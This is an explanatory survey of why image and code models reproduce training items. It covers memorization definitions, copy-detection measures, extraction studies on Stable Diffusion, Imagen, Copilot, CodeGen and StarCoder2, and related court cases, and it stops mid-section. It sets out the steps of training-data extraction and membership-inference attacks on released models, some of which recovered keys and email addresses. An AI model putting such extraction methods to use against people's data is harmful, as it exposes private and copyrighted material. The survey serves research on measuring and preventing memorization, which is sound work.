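# Why image and code models reproduce specific training items, and which training choices prevent it

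## What counts as reproducing a training item

Generative models produce images, text or computer code after training on very large collections of existing examples. Most of their output matches no single example, but sometimes a model reproduces a particular photograph, logo or function from its training data almost unchanged. This raises copyright problems for whoever made the original and privacy problems for whoever appears in it.

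The standard example is a photograph of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", from the training data of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) prompted the model with only her name, and it produced plainly the same picture, a little grainier and slightly shifted. Many other portraits would have fitted that prompt. When the prompt was "A Photograph of Barack Obama", the model produced a recognizable Obama, but no photograph in the training data came close to the output.

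### How image and code models learn

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that its developers trained it to remove noise from images. One training step takes a clean image x, draws random noise ε of the same size, and blends the two:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a sets the noise level. At a = 1 the image is clean, at a = 0 only noise remains, and at a = 0.25 the blend is half the original pixel values plus 0.87 times the noise. A neural network, the denoiser, receives x′ and the noise level and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε. The training program adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to shrink the squared difference between the estimated and real noise. Subtracting the estimated noise from x′ leaves an estimate of the clean image.

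To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, taking away a little noise at each step. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture. (Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image and expands the result at the end.)

Captions come in as a second input. During training a text encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the denoiser receives that list together with the noised image. At generation time the user's prompt takes the caption's place. Researchers call this conditioning. Most systems then strengthen the prompt's pull with a setting called guidance. At each step the software runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

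estimate = without prompt + w · (with prompt − without prompt)

At w = 1 this is the estimate with the prompt. Users commonly set w to around 7, which exaggerates the prompt's contribution. If the prompt is tied to one photograph, guidance can exaggerate that link too.

Code models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. For each position in a training file, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. To write code, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. The software can instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can give different results each time.

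The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model will write the full passage about once in 200 tries. At 0.99, it will do so about six times in ten. A model that regularly produces a long verbatim copy must therefore give almost every token a probability very close to 1.

### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

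People use "memorize" to mean several different things. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines it to keep lawyers and engineers from misunderstanding each other. Under this definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could recover a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Regurgitation happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Regurgitation is called extraction when someone prompts the model in order to obtain the copy. Researchers often use extraction because nobody can read a photograph or a function directly off the weights.

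Memorization is a property of the trained model, while regurgitation and extraction happen when someone uses it. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the difference with Google Books, which holds scans of complete books but permanently withholds some pages from searchers. Similarly, a filter on a code assistant can keep users from receiving a memorized function without changing the model's weights.

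The definition requires the output to reproduce a specific training item, not just general patterns. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast the Lotz portrait with images of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, which a user made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The character is unmistakable and may raise copyright questions, but no such scene existed for the model to copy, and it combined general patterns instead. They also address the objection that a clever enough prompt can get any output from any system. A program that merely prints its prompt will "generate" any newspaper article if the user types in the article first. Extraction is informative only when the output contains a good deal that the prompt did not supply, as when a person's name brings back an entire photograph.

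Courts have disagreed on whether the weights of such a model "contain" a copy in the legal sense. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics that it had output, a ruling now under appeal. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the picture agency Getty Images' photographs. Getty has taken that case to the Court of Appeal, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. American courts had not ruled on the question when *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reviewed the law.

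If a model's weights contained a copy of a training item, that copy would be presumptively infringing even if no one ever prompted the model to output it. Every download of the weights would also be presumptively infringing, and a plaintiff could ask a court to order the model destroyed.

The dispute over whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorized persists because weights resemble a copy in some ways but not others. American law treats an object as a copy if a work is fixed in it stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it, with a machine if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that this covers a model that has memorized a work, just as it covers a disk holding a film in a format people can't read directly. But nobody can point to the part of the weights that holds the work, and the same prompt may produce it on one run and not on the next. Lemley,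 who has represented Stability AI and Meta in copyright suits, said in The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) that he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one on request.

Lemley and Cooper tentatively expect courts to consider how easily a model reproduces a work. In their clearest case, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, the same way every time, from a short snippet of the book's opening. They think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. If a work emerges only after thousands of attempts, they think there is likely no legal copy, even though the model has memorized the work in the technical sense. On this view, showing that a model has memorized a photograph does not settle whether the model contains a legal copy. *The Files are in the Computer*, which Cooper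 also co-wrote, takes a broader position.

### How researchers measure a copy

The simplest measure for images is pixel distance, which is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values in two images of the same size. The Lotz pair has a distance of 0.031. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of about 3 percent of the full range. For the generated image of Obama, Carlini and colleagues found that even the four nearest training images were more than 0.3 away. A very small distance is strong evidence of copying when the picture has some detail. A large distance is only weak evidence against copying, because cropping a photograph or flipping it left to right can increase the distance even though any viewer would still call it the same photograph.

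Many studies use the SSCD (self-supervised copy detection) score to identify copied images. SSCD is a network trained to turn each image into a list of numbers that changes little when someone crops the image, recolours it or pastes text over it. The score measures how closely the lists for two images point in the same direction, and identical images score 1. Researchers usually count a pair that scores above about 0.5 as a copy, but this threshold is a convention, and pairs near it need human review.

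For code and text, the usual test prompts the model with 50 tokens from a training file and compares its continuation with the next 50 tokens in the file. An exact match is easy to check but misses obvious copies, such as one with a single renamed variable. Near-exact tests allow a few insertions, deletions or substitutions. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) allowed up to five in one of its measurements on books. The decoding method also matters, because greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt and misses a passage that the model would produce on, say, one sampled run in ten.

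Similarity measures are also used to count how often an item occurs in the training data. Counting only identical files misses many copies, because the web is full of resized and recompressed versions of the same picture. Comparing every pair of images at full resolution is impractical, because the 160 million images in Stable Diffusion's training set form nearly 13 quadrillion pairs and each image has over 780,000 pixel values. Carlini and colleagues instead used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to reduce each image to 512 numbers, and counted two images as near-duplicates if those numbers were close. CLIP responds largely to what a picture shows, so this count may include different photographs of the same scene. Any claim that a model copied an item "because it was repeated 100 times" therefore depends on how the repeats were counted.

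### When a match is evidence of memorization

Suppose a Python file in a training set opens with the MIT licence, a standard permission notice found at the top of many open-source files. Further down, the file has the loop `for i in range(len(items)):`, and then a function that converts readings from one laboratory's sensor, with eleven calibration constants and a misspelled comment. A code model reproduces all three when given the lines that precede each one.

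The loop is not evidence that the model memorized this file, since any competent model trained on other Python code would write it. The model has memorized the licence, but from thousands of files, so that match is not evidence about this one either. Similarly, Lemley and Cooper report that models often reproduce a book's copyright notice even when they reproduce little else of the book. Only the sensor function is evidence that the model memorized this file or a duplicate of it, because general programming knowledge would not produce those eleven constants in that order, let alone the spelling mistake. Images can be boilerplate too. For example, a generated Japanese flag will match thousands of files almost pixel for pixel.

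A model can sometimes reproduce predictable text it never trained on, and the best measurements of how often this happens come from language models. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from articles dated after it. Given 50 tokens of prompt, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages. The false-positive rate, based on the later passages, was 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the single false positive behind the 0.04 percent was text that had been in the training data after all. Code is more formulaic than encyclopedia prose, so short matches in code are probably even weaker evidence of memorization.

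The cleanest way to remove predictability from the picture is to train a second model without the item. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, built a measure on this idea:

memorization of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

The researchers trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections. Each model got a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not. They measured performance as the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly. A soup recipe scored 0.58, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on the recipe by 58 percentage points. Stock-option notices written from a template scored about 0.04, because models that hadn't seen a given notice had trained on many similar ones.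 The sensor function would score high like the recipe, while the loop and the licence would score low like the notices.

If a training set holds 100 copies of one portrait, removing a single copy changes almost nothing, so under this definition the portrait scores near zero even though the model reproduces it when prompted. Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of duplicates rose. For a repeated photograph, the useful comparison is therefore with a model trained on none of its near-duplicates. Cooper and colleagues apply the same rule to their control passages.

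Direct counterfactual tests, which compare models trained with and without an item, are mostly limited to smaller models built for the purpose, because retraining a large commercial model hundreds of times to check one image is impractical. Studies of released models mostly have to rely on long, distinctive matches or on comparison with similar material from outside the training data.

Membership inference is a weaker test than extraction, though people often confuse the two. The tester already has an item and wants to know whether it was in the training data. One method is to check whether the denoiser's error on a picture, or a code model's error on a file, is unusually low. A correct "yes" can do harm, for example by revealing that a hospital's training set included a certain patient's scan, but the test doesn't extract the item from the model. Carlini and colleagues rank membership inference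 below both extraction and an intermediate attack, in which someone who has part of an image recovers the rest.

An item can be in a model's training data without being recoverable from the model. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, yet when Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B with its opening sentences, the model wrote a different story. *The Da Vinci Code* is an intermediate case. Cooper and colleagues found that the same model assigned passages making up 68.5 percent of the book higher probabilities than anything in a later novel by the same author, which the model could not have trained on. But ordinary sampling would reliably return only 12.3 percent of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

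## Copies recovered from released image models

Carlini and colleagues found the Lotz photograph while searching for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 version of the model. Testing every training caption would have taken too much computation, so they chose the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, because earlier work had shown that models are far more likely to memorize repeated items. They used the captions of these images as prompts and generated 500 images per caption, or 175 million in total.

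The researchers next picked out likely copies without looking at the training images. A model that keeps producing the same picture for one prompt, whatever the starting noise, has probably memorized it, so they flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 outputs all closely matched one another. Ordinary pixel distance produced too many false matches, because two unrelated pictures with the same grey background can have a small distance between them. They therefore cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of corresponding tiles, which is small only when two images agree everywhere.

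They then compared the flagged outputs with the training data. Of these outputs, 94 were within a pixel distance of 0.15 of a training image, and a manual check confirmed that all were near-copies. They also inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs by eye and found 13 near-copies that the distance rule had missed, for a total of 107. Photographs of a recognizable person made up 58 percent of the near-copies, products for sale 17 percent, and logos and posters 14 percent. About a third carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse.

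Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. One hundred copies is only about one-millionth of the images the model trained on. The researchers searched only among heavily repeated images, so their results don't show that an image needs 100 repeats before a model will copy it. Repetition wasn't enough by itself, because more than 99.9 percent of the 350,000 captions produced no copy that the method could detect.

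Carlini and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released. They identified 23 memorized images using the 1,000 most repeated captions. This rate of 2.3 percent is far higher than Stable Diffusion's 0.03 percent, but some of the gap may come from the choice of prompts, since the Imagen captions came from the very top of the repetition ranking.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested whether a model can memorize an image that appears only once. It scored each training image by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP's 512-dimensional embedding space, then tried to extract the most unusual ones. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 top outliers, and none of the three had a duplicate in the training data, so repetition isn't strictly necessary. The same test recovered none of the top 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. This is weak evidence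 that Stable Diffusion doesn't memorize unique images, because at the rate found among repeated captions, 10,000 attempts would have produced only about three copies.

### How often ordinary prompts return a copy

The figure of 107 out of 350,000 could overstate or understate the chance that a user will get a copy. Few users type the exact caption of a heavily repeated photograph, and even fewer do so 500 times. But the method misses a picture that the model copies in only five of 500 outputs, as well as most cropped or partial copies. Carlini and colleagues present their attack mainly as a way to measure the worst case, in which someone already knows the captions.

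Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, instead used 100,000 prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, drawn at random from the public collection DiffusionDB. They ran these prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed many duplicates from the training data. About 1.2 percent of the outputs had an SSCD score above 0.5 with at least one training image.

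Some of those matches were false positives, pairs of pictures that scored as similar only because both had a simple texture. But the researchers compared the outputs with only about 400 million training images, roughly 40 percent of the full set, so they must have missed some copies. The 1.2 percent is therefore a rough estimate. It is consistent with the much lower figure from Carlini and colleagues, because an SSCD score of 0.5 can detect a copied object in an otherwise new picture, while a pixel distance of 0.15 requires nearly the whole image to match.

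A user can get a match to a training image without asking for anything like it. One prompt in the sample, "flower made of fire, black background, art by artgerm", produced a close match to a picture of orchids whose caption mentioned neither fire nor that artist.

### Copies with parts changed

Searching for near-identical outputs is expensive. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a shortcut. With an ordinary prompt, the picture is still a blur after one denoising step. With a memorized caption, a single step can already give a sharp picture. He scored each caption by how much the denoiser changed pure noise in that one step:

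score(caption) = ‖noise − denoiser(noise, caption)‖²

Here the denoiser's output is its estimate of the clean image, and a high score suggests a memorized caption. Webster computed this score for the captions of the 2 million most repeated images. For models whose internals he couldn't access, he generated several images in one step each, starting from different noise, and checked whether the same edges appeared in all of them. He estimated that this method needed about 2,000 times fewer runs of the denoiser per caption than the earlier attack.

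Some high-scoring captions gave sharp pictures that didn't match the image belonging to the caption. Webster looked for their source in LAION-2B, the collection of two billion captioned web images from which Stable Diffusion's training data came, and sorted the copies into three classes:

- An exact verbatim copy matches the training image that belongs to the caption.
- A retrieval verbatim copy matches a different training image.
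- A template verbatim copy matches a training image everywhere except in a fixed region. For example, a carpet seller's catalogue may show the same furnished room hundreds of times with a different carpet in each picture. The model reproduces the room and puts in a carpet of some other colour.

He then tried the prompts on other models, including two that hobbyists had made by training Stable Diffusion 1 further on images they chose.

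| Model | Exact | Retrieval | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Realistic Vision (based on Stable Diffusion 1) | 90 | 15 | 32 |
| OpenJourney (based on Stable Diffusion 1) | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The two hobbyist models still produced the copies, so someone who adapts a released model can unknowingly pass on its memorized images. Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF were both trained on deduplicated data, and most of the copies they still produced were templates. Deduplication can leave hundreds of versions of the same catalogue room in the training data, because pictures that show it with different carpets are not duplicates in the usual sense.

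The low counts for DeepFloyd and Midjourney don't show how much those models had memorized overall. Webster tested them with prompts he had found on Stable Diffusion 1, and for Midjourney he entered only about 100 by hand. Any image that Midjourney alone had memorized would not appear in the table.

Webster published his prompts, and researchers who test countermeasures now commonly use a set of 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 drawn from his work. In *MemBench*, Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) counted only 111 different memorized images in Webster's data for Stable Diffusion 1, treating images with the same layout as one. Much of what researchers believe about preventing copies is therefore based on about a hundred images from one 2022 model.

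Hong and colleagues extended the list without using the training data, partly because LAION had become unavailable. Their program starts with a sentence of blanks and changes one word at a time, choosing from words that a language model suggests. It favours changes that widen the gap between the denoiser's estimates with and without the prompt at the first step, since this gap tends to be unusually large for memorized prompts. For each promising prompt, they generated 100 images, kept any picture that appeared repeatedly, ran a reverse image search for it on the web and checked the result by hand.

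Hong and colleagues found 151 memorized images in Stable Diffusion 1 and 55 in Stable Diffusion 2, including shirts and rugs that were on sale at the time. For some of the Stable Diffusion 2 images, there were more than 100 images on the web with the same layout in different colours. They suggest that these repeated layouts explain why the model still copies after deduplication. This explanation fits Webster's results but remains a hypothesis, because finding a picture on the web doesn't prove it was in the training set.

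The word "template" covers copies that differ a lot in seriousness, from a reused plain studio background to someone's artwork reproduced on a new background. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure called FB-Mem to distinguish these cases. A segmentation program splits the generated image and the training image into foreground and background. FB-Mem first compares the whole images using a score for similarity of structure and contrast. If they match, the output counts as a verbatim copy. If not, FB-Mem compares the foregrounds and then the backgrounds, and labels the output by the first part that matches.

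To choose the similarity score, the researchers labelled 1,500 generated images by hand. SSCD separated verbatim copies from new images almost perfectly. It was less reliable at telling verbatim copies from partial ones, and it could miss a near-identical picture if a small region differed.

Di and colleagues also found that 20 images generated from a single prompt could match as many as 17 different training images. Some of these may be recoloured versions of each other, since the set contains many catalogue pictures from companies such as Shaw Floors. Even so, the finding means that searching for one recurring picture will miss some memorized prompts.

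### Copies from everyday product names

The experiments so far mostly used training captions or program-optimized prompts. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, asked whether someone could get a copy by accident. They guessed that much of the repeated material came from print-on-demand shops, where software pastes thousands of designs onto the same photograph of a T-shirt or a shower curtain. They collected 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirt", from archived shop pages and added a word or two, such as "floral" or "blue", to the front of each.

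On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 of the 108 phrases returned at least one copied template, and Yarkoni and colleagues identified 67 templates in all. They generated 11,400 images, while Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million. However, the two studies counted different things, and Yarkoni and colleagues found many of their matches by eye. To check their judgment, they showed 70 volunteers source images beside generated ones and asked which had copied elements. The volunteers' answers largely agreed with the researchers' labels.

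Some of the copies showed real people. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" returned the face of a person who had modelled for a shop. Unlike someone who asks for Ann Graham Lotz and expects to see her, someone who asks for a T-shirt would probably assume that the person wearing it doesn't exist. Other outputs mixed several sources, such as a figure with the tattoo from one person's photograph and the hair from another's. Measures that compare whole images, or even whole foregrounds, can miss such blends.

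Yarkoni and colleagues then searched two collections of real users' prompts for their product phrases. The phrases occurred in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, well under one percent of each. The researchers ran 35 short prompts from these, including "Walter White wall mural", on their own system. Copied templates appeared for 8 of the 20 prompts from Midjourney users and 7 of the 15 from Stable Diffusion users. These results show that ordinary requests can trigger copying, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose short prompts containing phrases they already suspected.

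### Newer models

Researchers know much less about the models people use now. No one appears to have searched for copies from SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or the current commercial generators on the scale that Carlini and colleagues did for earlier models. Di and colleagues say they stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.4 because there were no known memorized prompts for newer models.

The limited evidence comes mostly from trying old prompts on new models. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) ran the 500 standard prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.0, and only 39 gave an SSCD score above 0.3, which is well below the usual threshold for a copy. Most of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 memorized have therefore not carried over. But Stable Diffusion 3.0 could have memorized other pictures, which these prompts would be unlikely to reveal.

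*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describes a search for copies of training images modelled on that of Carlini and colleagues. The developers used it to check their deduplication method and ran it on small models trained for that purpose, not on the model they released.

Yarkoni and colleagues tried their product phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. All three still produced some recognizable copies, though fewer than the older models did. In Midjourney v6.1, "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" produced a picture closely resembling a shop photograph that earlier models had copied almost exactly. The researchers give examples but no rates. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten images that an earlier release, Midjourney v6, appears to have memorized, many of them pictures of celebrities.

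*MMDT* (2025), a broader test of several models including OpenAI's DALL·E 3, used 994 training captions about named people and personal life. It found no evident pixel-level copying. Six of the models did reproduce the "Getty Images" watermark, but a watermark is boilerplate, like the MIT licence in code, and doesn't tie the output to any one photograph. The researchers compared images by their CLIP embeddings, so the test provides little evidence about partial copies.

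Tests of current commercial systems tend not to measure whether a model returns a particular training image. For example, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) instead measures how readily OpenAI's GPT Image 1, Google's Nano Banana and other systems draw protected characters, company logos and celebrities.

The largest recent set of copies comes from a different kind of generator, the image autoregressive model, which turns a picture into a sequence of tokens and predicts them much as a code model predicts the next token in a file. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They first fed in each training image, measured how accurately the model predicted its tokens, and kept the five best-predicted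 images in each of 1,000 categories. They then gave the model only the opening tokens of each selected image and let it complete the rest, counting the result as a copy if its SSCD score was at least 0.75.

Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered 698 training images this way from the largest version of VAR, 36 from the largest RAR and 5 from the largest MAR, but none from the smaller versions. They contrast their 5,000 attempts per model with the 175 million images needed for Stable Diffusion. The comparison is uneven because Carlini and colleagues supplied only a caption, while this method supplies an image's opening tokens. In VAR, which works from coarse to fine, those tokens describe a rough version of the whole picture and so give a considerable hint. The hint can't fully explain the copies, however, because the method never reproduced pictures from a set that the models had not trained on.

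### Why these searches can't isolate a cause

Researchers who choose their prompts from the most repeated images can be expected to find copies of repeated images. Likewise, Yarkoni and colleagues looked for product templates and found them. Hong and colleagues did not choose images in advance, but their program can only find prompts that influence the output as strongly as those in known cases.

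An earlier test by Somepalli's group, summarized by Yarkoni and colleagues, comes closest to a random sample. The group drew 9,000 captions at random from 12 million images and found 170 copies, or about 2 percent. But Stable Diffusion had received extra training on those 12 million images near the end, and a typical image in the sample had about 11 duplicates in the training data. The test therefore can't show what happens to an image that appears only once, early in training.

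Possible causes also tend to occur together. A photograph that appears on 200 websites often has the same caption on most of them. Webster found that images reproduced exactly from his prompts shared captions with their duplicates more often than other heavily repeated images did. The copying could result from repeating the image or from repeatedly pairing it with the same caption, or it may require both. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Imagen was larger than Stable Diffusion and was trained for longer on a smaller dataset, and any of these differences could explain why it reproduced unrepeated outliers when Stable Diffusion did not. To separate these explanations, researchers have to train models themselves and change one factor at a time.

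## Copies recovered from released code models

Most of the image studies started from prompts that researchers had picked because they might return a copy. For code, GitHub (2021) also counted copies produced during ordinary use of its assistant, Copilot, which suggests the next lines while a programmer types. Nearly 300 employees had used an early version in their daily work. A GitHub engineer searched the 453,780 Python suggestions they had received by early May 2021 for passages from Copilot's training data.

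A program first searched for suggestions that shared an identical run of at least 60 "words" with the training code. It counted brackets and punctuation marks as words and ignored spacing. An average line has about ten such words, so a match needed about six lines, including any the programmer had already typed. The search found only 473. After dropping near-repeats, the engineer sorted the remaining 185 by hand. Of these, 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code that nearly everyone would write the same way, so they were not quotations in any useful sense. The other 41 shared something specific with existing code or comments.

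That is about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot for Python.

All 41 passages occurred in at least 10 different training files, and 35 occurred in more than 100. One was the GNU General Public License, which appeared more than 700,000 times in the training data and which Copilot suggested for an empty file. Copilot mostly reproduced training code near the start of a file, when there was little code to indicate what the program would do. As a file grows, it becomes less like any other file, and a passage common to many files is less likely to fit. GitHub later required a minimum amount of code before Copilot would suggest anything, which would have prevented some of these copies.

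This was a company's study of its own product, tested by its own staff and Microsoft's. The search could also miss a copy with a few renamed variables. Copilot may have memorized rarer code too, even though every copied passage the study found appeared in ten or more files. A function from a single project would show up only if one of the employees happened to type the lines that lead into it.

### What the first audits recovered

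In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) deliberately tried to extract training code from CodeParrot, an open Python model with 1.5 billion weights. They chose it partly because its training data was public and small enough to search. They prompted the model with only the marker that opens a document and generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each. In these outputs they found 40,125 different runs of six or more lines that exactly matched the training data.

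Much of the copied text was boilerplate. Yang and colleagues classified a random sample of 381 copied passages, some of which fell into several categories. Licence or copyright text appeared in 216 of them, and 129 contained import statements, the lines that load other software at the top of a file. Only 39 contained the definition of a method, which is a function attached to a particular kind of object. The researchers had no comparison model trained without these passages, so they couldn't tell how many any competent Python model would have written.

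But that can't explain some of the output, including 25 keys (strings that work like passwords for software) and 914 email addresses, all identical to ones in the training data.

Yang and colleagues ranked outputs from a larger model, StarCoder, by how likely they were to be memorized. They searched GitHub for the top 100 and found matching code for 75. One output listed several cryptocurrency addresses and a contact email. The addresses matched a file on GitHub, but the email did not. StarCoder's developers had replaced email addresses in the data before training, so the researchers think the model reproduced the edited file, including the substitute email.

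In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) took 150-token passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and gave the first 100 tokens of each to CodeGen 2B, a code model from Salesforce. They randomly selected 1,000 of the passages it completed exactly, then tested a range of models on the same endings with only 50 tokens of prompt.

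The largest model, CodeGen 16B, completed 47 percent of the passages that the smaller CodeGen 2B had already completed from 100-token prompts. Because the passages were selected this way, the figure is weak evidence of how much of all code the larger model has memorized. With 50-token prompts, CodeGen 2B completed only 30 percent of the same passages.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran a similar test on prose, and the best text model completed 73 percent of the passages. They concluded that code models memorize less than text models do. The comparison is weak, though, because only the prose set was checked to ensure that each prompt had a single continuation in the training data. The same 50 tokens of code may continue differently in different files, and a model that reproduced the continuation from another file would count as having failed.

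The prose test also had a better control. GPT-2, an older text model that had not trained on the collection the passages came from, completed at most 1.8 percent of them, so very few could be guessed without memorization. The closest control for code was GPT-Neo, which was trained mostly on text and completed 5.8 percent of the code passages. But its training data included some code from GitHub, so part of that 5.8 percent may be memorization.

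### Which kinds of code come back

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, repeated the test with Java and a newer model, StarCoder2. They chose passages with more than three duplicates in the training data, without checking in advance whether a model could complete them. The largest version, with 15 billion weights, completed 45.5 percent of the passages when prompted with 100 tokens and 54.9 percent when prompted with 250.

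Both groups sorted their passages by type. The table gives the share of each type that the largest model completed exactly. The last column shows StarCoder2 after Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of new files).

| Type of passage | CodeGen 16B (Python) | StarCoder2 15B (Java) | StarCoder2 15B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and other data | 69% | 81% | 29% |
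| Licence text | 54% | 76% | 12% |
| Ordinary code | 44% | 35% | 16% |
| Documentation | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| Tests | 43% | 8% | 8% |

The first two columns come from different selections of passages, so the useful comparisons are within a column. CodeGen's licence figure is based on only 13 passages. Both models reproduced lookup tables and similar data most often. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest this is because such passages are dense with information and hard to generalize, like the calibration constants in the sensor function.

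A newer experiment complicates this explanation. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, a study of private fine-tuning, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six code models on 25 recent Python projects and excluded any passage that a model could already produce before fine-tuning. Among the rest, the models were more likely to memorize passages that occurred often and less dense passages, which a compression program could shrink a lot. The results may disagree partly because Catal and colleagues also counted near-matches, and a model can probably come close to a simple, repetitive passage more easily than to a table of numbers.

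Catal and colleagues found that licences were by far the most memorized type of passage, although only about 20 of their 3,000 test passages were licences. In the CodeParrot study, more than half of the sampled copies contained licence or copyright text. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that only about 1% of the passages they recovered from CodeGen 2B were licences.

Much of that difference comes from the prompt's position in the file. Yang and colleagues gave CodeParrot no prompt, so it wrote as if at the top of a new file, where licences usually are. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took passages from anywhere in a file. When Yang and colleagues prompted CodeParrot with the opening line of a function, which is closer to how programmers use an assistant, the number of sampled copies containing working code rose from 239 to 304 out of 381. An audit that starts every output from an empty file will therefore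 overstate how much of the copying is harmless boilerplate for someone halfway through a program.

### After fine-tuning

Companies often adapt a released code model to their own projects, so Salerno and colleagues tested how this affects the training passages a model can already reproduce. They fine-tuned StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files for three passes. Given 100 tokens of prompt, the largest version completed 45.5 percent of the original training passages tested before fine-tuning and 15.5 percent afterwards. Nearly all of the drop came in the first pass, and the completion rate fell most for licences.

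The missing copies may still have been in the model. The researchers used greedy decoding, which can miss a copy if its next token has dropped from most likely to second most likely. With 250 tokens of prompt, the fine-tuned model still completed 23.5 percent of the old passages. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that CodeGen 2B completed 58 percent of their prose passages before its training on code and 20 percent afterwards. The hobbyist versions of Stable Diffusion that Webster studied also kept producing copies from the original training data.

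The fine-tuned model also memorized some of the new files. StarCoder2 15B completed 61 percent of the passages that occurred more than three times in them. It had completed 30 percent of these passages before fine-tuning, even though the files came from a collection that leaves out near-duplicates of StarCoder's earlier training data. About half of the apparent memorization therefore had some other source, such as the formulaic style of Java or fragments that also occur elsewhere. The completion rate rose from 2.3 to 7.5 percent for passages that occurred only once.

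### Licences and current assistants

A copied function is still covered by its original licence. Permissive licences such as MIT let people reuse code if they keep the notice, while copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License require anyone who distributes a program built on the code to share its source on the same terms. A programmer who accepts a copied suggestion without knowing where it came from can violate either kind. Training only on permissively licensed projects doesn't fully solve this. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) reports that Katzy and colleagues checked the licences in code training sets and found inconsistencies in every set.

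Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial assistants. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a Copilot add-on that instead searches the web for code similar to a suggestion and reports the licence of the likely source. This can help a programmer decide whether to use the suggestion, but similar code on the web doesn't prove that the assistant copied it.

Some evidence suggests that recent models still return copies. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) mention that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test built from real bug fixes in open-source projects, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes almost word for word. Meeus and colleagues study how much copying such comparisons of wording miss.

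### Copies in different words

One function in the training data of OLMo 3, an open language model, calculates a salesperson's commission from a city and an amount of sales. It covers three Bulgarian cities, and its entry for Varna pairs each sales threshold with a rate:

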